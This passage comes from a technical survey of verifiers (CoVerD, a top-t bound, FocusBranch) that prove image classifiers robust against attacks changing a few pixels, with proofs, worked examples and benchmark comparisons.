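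For images on which the network was robust, CoVerD was faster than Calzone by an average factor of 1.3 at t = 3, 2.8 at t = 4 and 5.1 at t = 5. The speedup grows with t, as do the excess blocks in Calzone's coverings, but it is smaller than the difference in covering size. Dividing 4.04 by 0.92 would suggest a factor of 4.4 at t = 4, and the same division for t = 5 gives nearly 10. The comparison is rough because these averages cover different ranges of block sizes. Still, a smaller speedup makes sense because both verifiers also spend time on sampling and refinements, and Calzone could already avoid its worst coverings by choosing another block size.

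Calzone is still faster in some easy cases. At t = 3 this happens occasionally, usually when the analysis is short. At t = 4 it happened for thirteen images in the main comparison, and both verifiers finished all of them within seven minutes. Among the cases hardest for Calzone, it was faster on only two images. The network was not robust on either, and CoVerD finished both within 140 seconds. On such images the order of the blocks can matter more than their number, because the analysis ends at the first adversarial image.

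The group then tested CoVerD on three networks, using harder cases than any it had given Calzone, with t up to 6. CoVerD finished 73 percent of these cases within five hours, including those where it found an attack, so the share of images it proved robust is lower. For some images, it proved robustness against six-pixel attacks within 42 minutes.

A five-hour limit on eight processors is generous, and CoVerD does much worse with less time. Deng and colleagues gave it half an hour per image at t = 5, on a server with four newer H100 processors, and left out every image for which they already knew a successful attack. It proved 100 of the remaining 740 cases. These included 99 of the 319 cases with convolutional networks, whose neurons each take input from a small patch of the image, but only one of the 421 with fully connected networks. In a fully connected network, every free pixel affects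 every neuron of the first layer, which probably makes GPUPoly's limits too loose on all but small blocks.

Better coverings can't help much with that. In the MNIST run, each set of four pixels lay in only 1.04 blocks on average, so removing the remaining overlap while keeping the same mix of block sizes would save about 4 percent of the first round of calls. The larger problem is that GPUPoly has to prove robustness for each block with all of its pixels free to change at once. A typical block has 34 pixels, but the attacker may change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's next verifier removes that requirement.

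## Tighter bounds for few-pixel changes, and a rival verifier

An attacker can produce only the images in a block's box that have at most t changed pixels. Including the others loosens GPUPoly's bounds unnecessarily. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, which appeared in March 2026 in the AAAI conference's special track on AI alignment, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen modify GPUPoly to check only the images that the attacker can produce. These images form a t-ball within the block. Like any t-ball, it isn't convex, which raises the question of how much precision a method built for convex sets must lose on it.

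### The convex hull of a t-ball

To describe the convex hull of a t-ball, the tightest convex set around it, measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel that starts at 0.2 has a fraction of 0.5 when it reaches 0.6, halfway to white, and also when it reaches 0.1, halfway to black. If δᵢ(y) is the fraction for pixel i in image y, the theorem is

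convex hull of the t-ball = all images y in the bounding box with δ₁(y) + … + δₖ(y) ≤ t.

The bounding box lets every pixel of the block take any allowed value. On its own, the condition on the sum describes a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The polytope resembles an L1 ball, which limits the total change over all pixels, but its scale differs in each direction, since a pixel at 0.2 can increase four times as much as it can decrease. For a colour pixel, δ is the largest of the fractions for its three channels.

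For example, with t = 1, a black image with two pixels turned half grey lies outside the ball but inside the hull, because its fractions add up to 1.

One half of the proof is short. An image in the t-ball has at most t fractions above 0, and each is at most 1, so their sum is at most t. The ball therefore lies inside both the box and the polytope. Both are convex, so their intersection is convex and contains the hull.

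The other half uses the extreme points of the intersection, which are the points that don't lie midway between two others in it. A closed, bounded convex set is the hull of its extreme points, so it is enough to show that these all belong to the t-ball. Suppose an image in the intersection has a pixel with a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. If the fractions sum to less than t, one can raise or lower that fraction slightly without leaving the intersection, so the image lies midway between two others. If they sum to exactly t, a whole number, a second pixel must also have a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. Raising either fraction and lowering the other by the same small amount keeps the sum at t, so the image again lies midway between two others. An extreme point therefore has only fractions of 0 and 1, with at most t ones, so it differs from the original in at most t pixels.

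### Adding only the t largest effects

GPUPoly bounds a neuron with linear functions of the pixels, then finds the neuron's limits by computing the minimum or maximum of these functions over the input set. A linear function has the same minimum over a t-ball as over the ball's convex hull, so the ball's lack of convexity is not a problem at this step if one can compute the minimum over the ball.

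This turns out to be easy. Let x be the original image and split the function into its value at x and the effects of the changes:

Σ wᵢyᵢ = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ).

Let dᵢ be the lowest value that the effect wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) can take. It is never above 0, because the pixel can keep its old value. Over a box, every effect can take its lowest value at once, so the minimum is the value at x plus all the dᵢ. Over a t-ball, at most t effects differ from 0, so the minimum is the value at x plus the t lowest dᵢ. This is the top-t bound, and the maximum is computed the same way from the highest effects. If all 34 pixels of a block had equal effects, the box would add 34 of them, while the top-t bound with t = 4 would add only four.

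The calculation doesn't rely on the theorem about the hull, but the theorem adds an explicit description of the hull. Since the bound is already exact on the hull, no other convex set containing the ball could improve it.

The idea is older. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, mainly studied attackers who alter one small square of an image, but they also gave a formula for scattered pixels. For each neuron in the first layer, the formula sums the t largest absolute weights, and it uses plain intervals for later layers. This treats every pixel as if it could change by 1 in either direction, even one that is already white. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, presented auto_LiRPA, a general program for propagating linear bounds, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also credit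 them with a top-t bound. Both earlier versions assume greyscale pixels between 0 and 1, while the new one allows any range and several colour channels.

The difference matters in practice because many networks take rescaled inputs. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA reported some images as robust despite known attacks within the limit. The mathematics was sound, but the code assumed values between 0 and 1 regardless of the range the user had given.

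### Three bounds on one neuron

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work through a small network with three pixels, each ranging from −1 to 1. The original values are −0.3, 0 and 0.65, and the attacker may change two of them. One neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 for the original image. Changing the first, second or third pixel alone can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

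| Input set | Amount subtracted from 3.95 | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| Polytope without the box | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |
| t-ball (top-t) | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |

The aim is to prove that the network's output is never negative. The proof fails with the box, which gives the output a lower limit of −1, and also with the polytope. It succeeds with the top-t bound, which raises the limit to 0.05. An improvement of 1.4 at one neuron can matter this much because imprecision builds up from layer to layer.

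The polytope does badly although it is hardly bigger than the hull. Its volume is tᵏ/k! times that of the box. For a block of 34 pixels and t = 4, that is about 10⁻¹⁸ of the box, and only 0.2 percent more than the volume of the hull. But a linear function takes its minimum at a corner, and the polytope's corners are long spikes with almost no volume. At the tip of a spike, the whole allowance of t goes to a single pixel, which moves t times as far as its range permits. In the example, the third pixel goes from 0.65 to −2.65, although its range ends at −1. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the methods on real networks, the polytope proved even fewer blocks than the box once t was above 4.

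### What the tighter bound achieves

If the top-t bound were precise enough, one call could cover all 784 pixels without coverings. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this for t = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. On a fully connected MNIST network, the bound proved robustness for 94 of the 97 images that Calzone had found robust. On four convolutional MNIST networks, it did so for 57 of 93, 43 of 94, 36 of 95 and none of 94. It proved none on the two Fashion-MNIST networks or the CIFAR-10 network, where Calzone had found 75, 83 and 61 images robust.

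These failures probably occur because the bound is exact for only one linear function at a time. Each neuron's limits must allow for the pixel that affects it most, so the limits across a layer allow for changes to many different pixels, although the attacker can change only one. This makes the ReLU approximations loose.

Restricting the pixels to a block reduces the problem. In tests with 500 random blocks of each size up to 200, the top-t bound never had a lower success rate than the box. The gain was largest for large blocks and small t, where the box includes the most unnecessary changes. Each check took about as long as before. To save GPU memory, the new code passes the effects between threads in single precision instead of double, so a proof depends on the code rounding these less precise numbers in the safe direction.

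CoVerD can use the new bound without changing its coverings, and because verification now succeeds more often on large blocks, it needs fewer blocks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran both versions three times each on CoVerD's hardest cases, with the same number of processors and five-hour limit as before. On robust images, the new version was faster by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. For the first MNIST test image, with a fully connected network and t = 4, the time fell from about 24 minutes to 3.4 minutes.

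These factors leave out the seven images on which the old version ran out of time in all three runs. The new version proved six of them robust, taking between one and three and a half hours for each. The smallest gain was on the largest network, at t = 3. On images that weren't robust, the new version was sometimes slower, though chance plays a large part in such times. One of these images took between 2 and 3 minutes with the old version and up to 21 minutes with the new one.

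### FocusBranch: confining only some of the changes

Even with the top-t bound, CoVerD has to place all t changed pixels inside one block. In November 2026, Deng and three colleagues at Simon Fraser University presented FocusBranch, which does not have this requirement.

Each node in FocusBranch consists of a set S of pixels and a level l, and it contains every image in the t-ball with at most t − l changed pixels outside S. If the attacker uses all t changes, at least l of them must lie in S, and the others can be anywhere in the image.

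Some proofs become much shorter this way. At level 1, the 784 nodes whose set S is a single pixel cover the whole t-ball, because every attack changes at least one pixel. With t = 5, a proof for one of these nodes rules out attacks on all 15.5 billion sets of five pixels that include its pixel. A block of 50 pixels contains only 2.1 million sets of five. But the node is harder to prove, since the other four changes can fall anywhere in the image.

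Deng and colleagues give an example with an eight-pixel image and t = 4. The node with S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2 includes an attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, since only 5 and 6 lie outside S. It excludes an attack on 2, 4, 5 and 7, since three of those pixels lie outside S. To bound a linear function over the node, FocusBranch takes the l largest effects within S and then the t − l largest among all remaining pixels. In the example, the largest effects in S belong to pixels 1 and 7, and the largest of the rest to pixels 2 and 4. The top-t bound for the whole ball would use pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, which have larger effects, but the node excludes an attack on all four.

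If FocusBranch can't prove a node, it splits the node in one of two ways:

- When S has more than l pixels, it keeps the level and covers S with smaller sets, as Calzone does when it refines a block. The node above becomes three nodes at level 2, with the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}. Every pair of pixels from S lies in at least one of them.
- When S has exactly l pixels, it adds one pixel to S and raises the level by one. The node with S = {1, 3} and l = 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each other pixel of the image.

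The second kind of split also lets FocusBranch skip some nodes. For example, the node with S = {1, 2, 3} at level 3 lies inside each of the level-2 nodes for {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so FocusBranch can skip it once it has proved any of the three. Splitting stops when S has t pixels and l equals t. Such a node is an ordinary box with t free pixels, and a MILP solver decides it if the bounds can't. Of the 2,799 proofs in the main experiments, 206 needed the solver.

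At level 0, the node is the whole t-ball and the method reduces to the plain top-t bound. Starting at level t gives CoVerD with top-t. FocusBranch samples nodes at every level, measures how often and how fast it can prove them, and starts at the level with the shortest predicted time.

### How even the comparison is

Deng and colleagues compared the verifiers on the same 740 cases with t = 5. The original CoVerD had proved 100 of them, CoVerD with top-t proved 375, and FocusBranch proved 641. FocusBranch proved 87.2 percent of the cases on fully connected networks and 85.9 percent on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5 and 61.4 percent for CoVerD with top-t. At t = 6, FocusBranch proved 367 of 646 cases and CoVerD with top-t proved 131.

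All the verifiers had the same hardware and the same half-hour limit for these cases. The limit affects the counts, because proofs that would have taken the slower program an hour are not counted. Deng and colleagues looked for attacks mainly with σ-zero and left out images with a known attack. This is reasonable for a test of proving robustness, but the results don't show which verifier is better at finding attacks.

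Eight of the 13 networks come from the CoVerD experiments. Deng and colleagues trained the other five, all fully connected, with a method designed to resist few-pixel attacks, which makes proofs easier. FocusBranch also led on the one fully connected network from the CoVerD experiments, where it proved 47 of 68 cases at t = 5 and CoVerD with top-t proved only 9, so the choice of networks doesn't explain its lead.

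Batching has a larger influence. FocusBranch can bound hundreds or thousands of nodes at once on a graphics processor, while CoVerD with top-t checks one block per call. To their credit, Deng and colleagues measured the effect by running both programs on a single processor without batching, at t = 5 and 6, and at t = 3 for the two hardest networks:

| Networks and conditions | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-t |
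|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four processors, t = 5 | 367 of 421 | 179 of 421 |
| Convolutional, four processors, t = 5 | 274 of 319 | 196 of 319 |
| Fully connected, one processor, no batching | 292 of 781 | 197 of 781 |
| Convolutional, one processor, no batching | 140 of 619 | 155 of 619 |

On fully connected networks, FocusBranch keeps a clear lead even without batching. On four of the networks trained for the study, it proved 268 cases with one processor, while CoVerD with top-t proved 201 with four. The new kind of node must account for much of this lead, since FocusBranch nearly always started below level t on these networks.

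The lead disappears on convolutional networks. The difference between 140 and 155 is too small to favour either program, because when Deng and colleagues repeated the test on one fully connected network, FocusBranch's proofs rose from 15 to 18 and those of CoVerD with top-t fell from 18 to 12. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch almost always starts at level t, where its method is essentially the same as CoVerD with top-t, so its advantage there comes mainly from batching.

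Deng and colleagues attribute this to the small patches that convolutional neurons take as input. If a first-layer neuron's patch has 16 pixels, a block of 34 pixels chosen at random from 784 includes only 0.7 of them on average, so most of these neurons can hardly change. But if even one or two changes can fall anywhere in the image, the bound for each neuron has to allow for them falling on the most influential pixels in its patch.

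The CIFAR-10 comparison is uneven, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. It covers five images at t = 3, of which FocusBranch proved four and CoVerD with top-t proved three. Their server couldn't run CoVerD with top-t with the required 50 MILP processes, so they took its times from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's experiments on eight A100 processors and counted anything over half an hour as a failure. With its original limit of five hours, CoVerD with top-t had proved all five. FocusBranch took a little over two minutes for each of the three images that both proved within half an hour, compared with 26 to 28 minutes for CoVerD with top-t, but the hardware was different.

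Deng and colleagues also list limits of FocusBranch. The largest network they tested has about 35,000 neurons, and they tested it only at t = 3. Overlapping nodes cause repeated work, as overlapping blocks do in CoVerD. FocusBranch also finishes each level before starting the next, which suits batching but delays the small boxes where the MILP solver could find an attack. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend running a separate attack program first.
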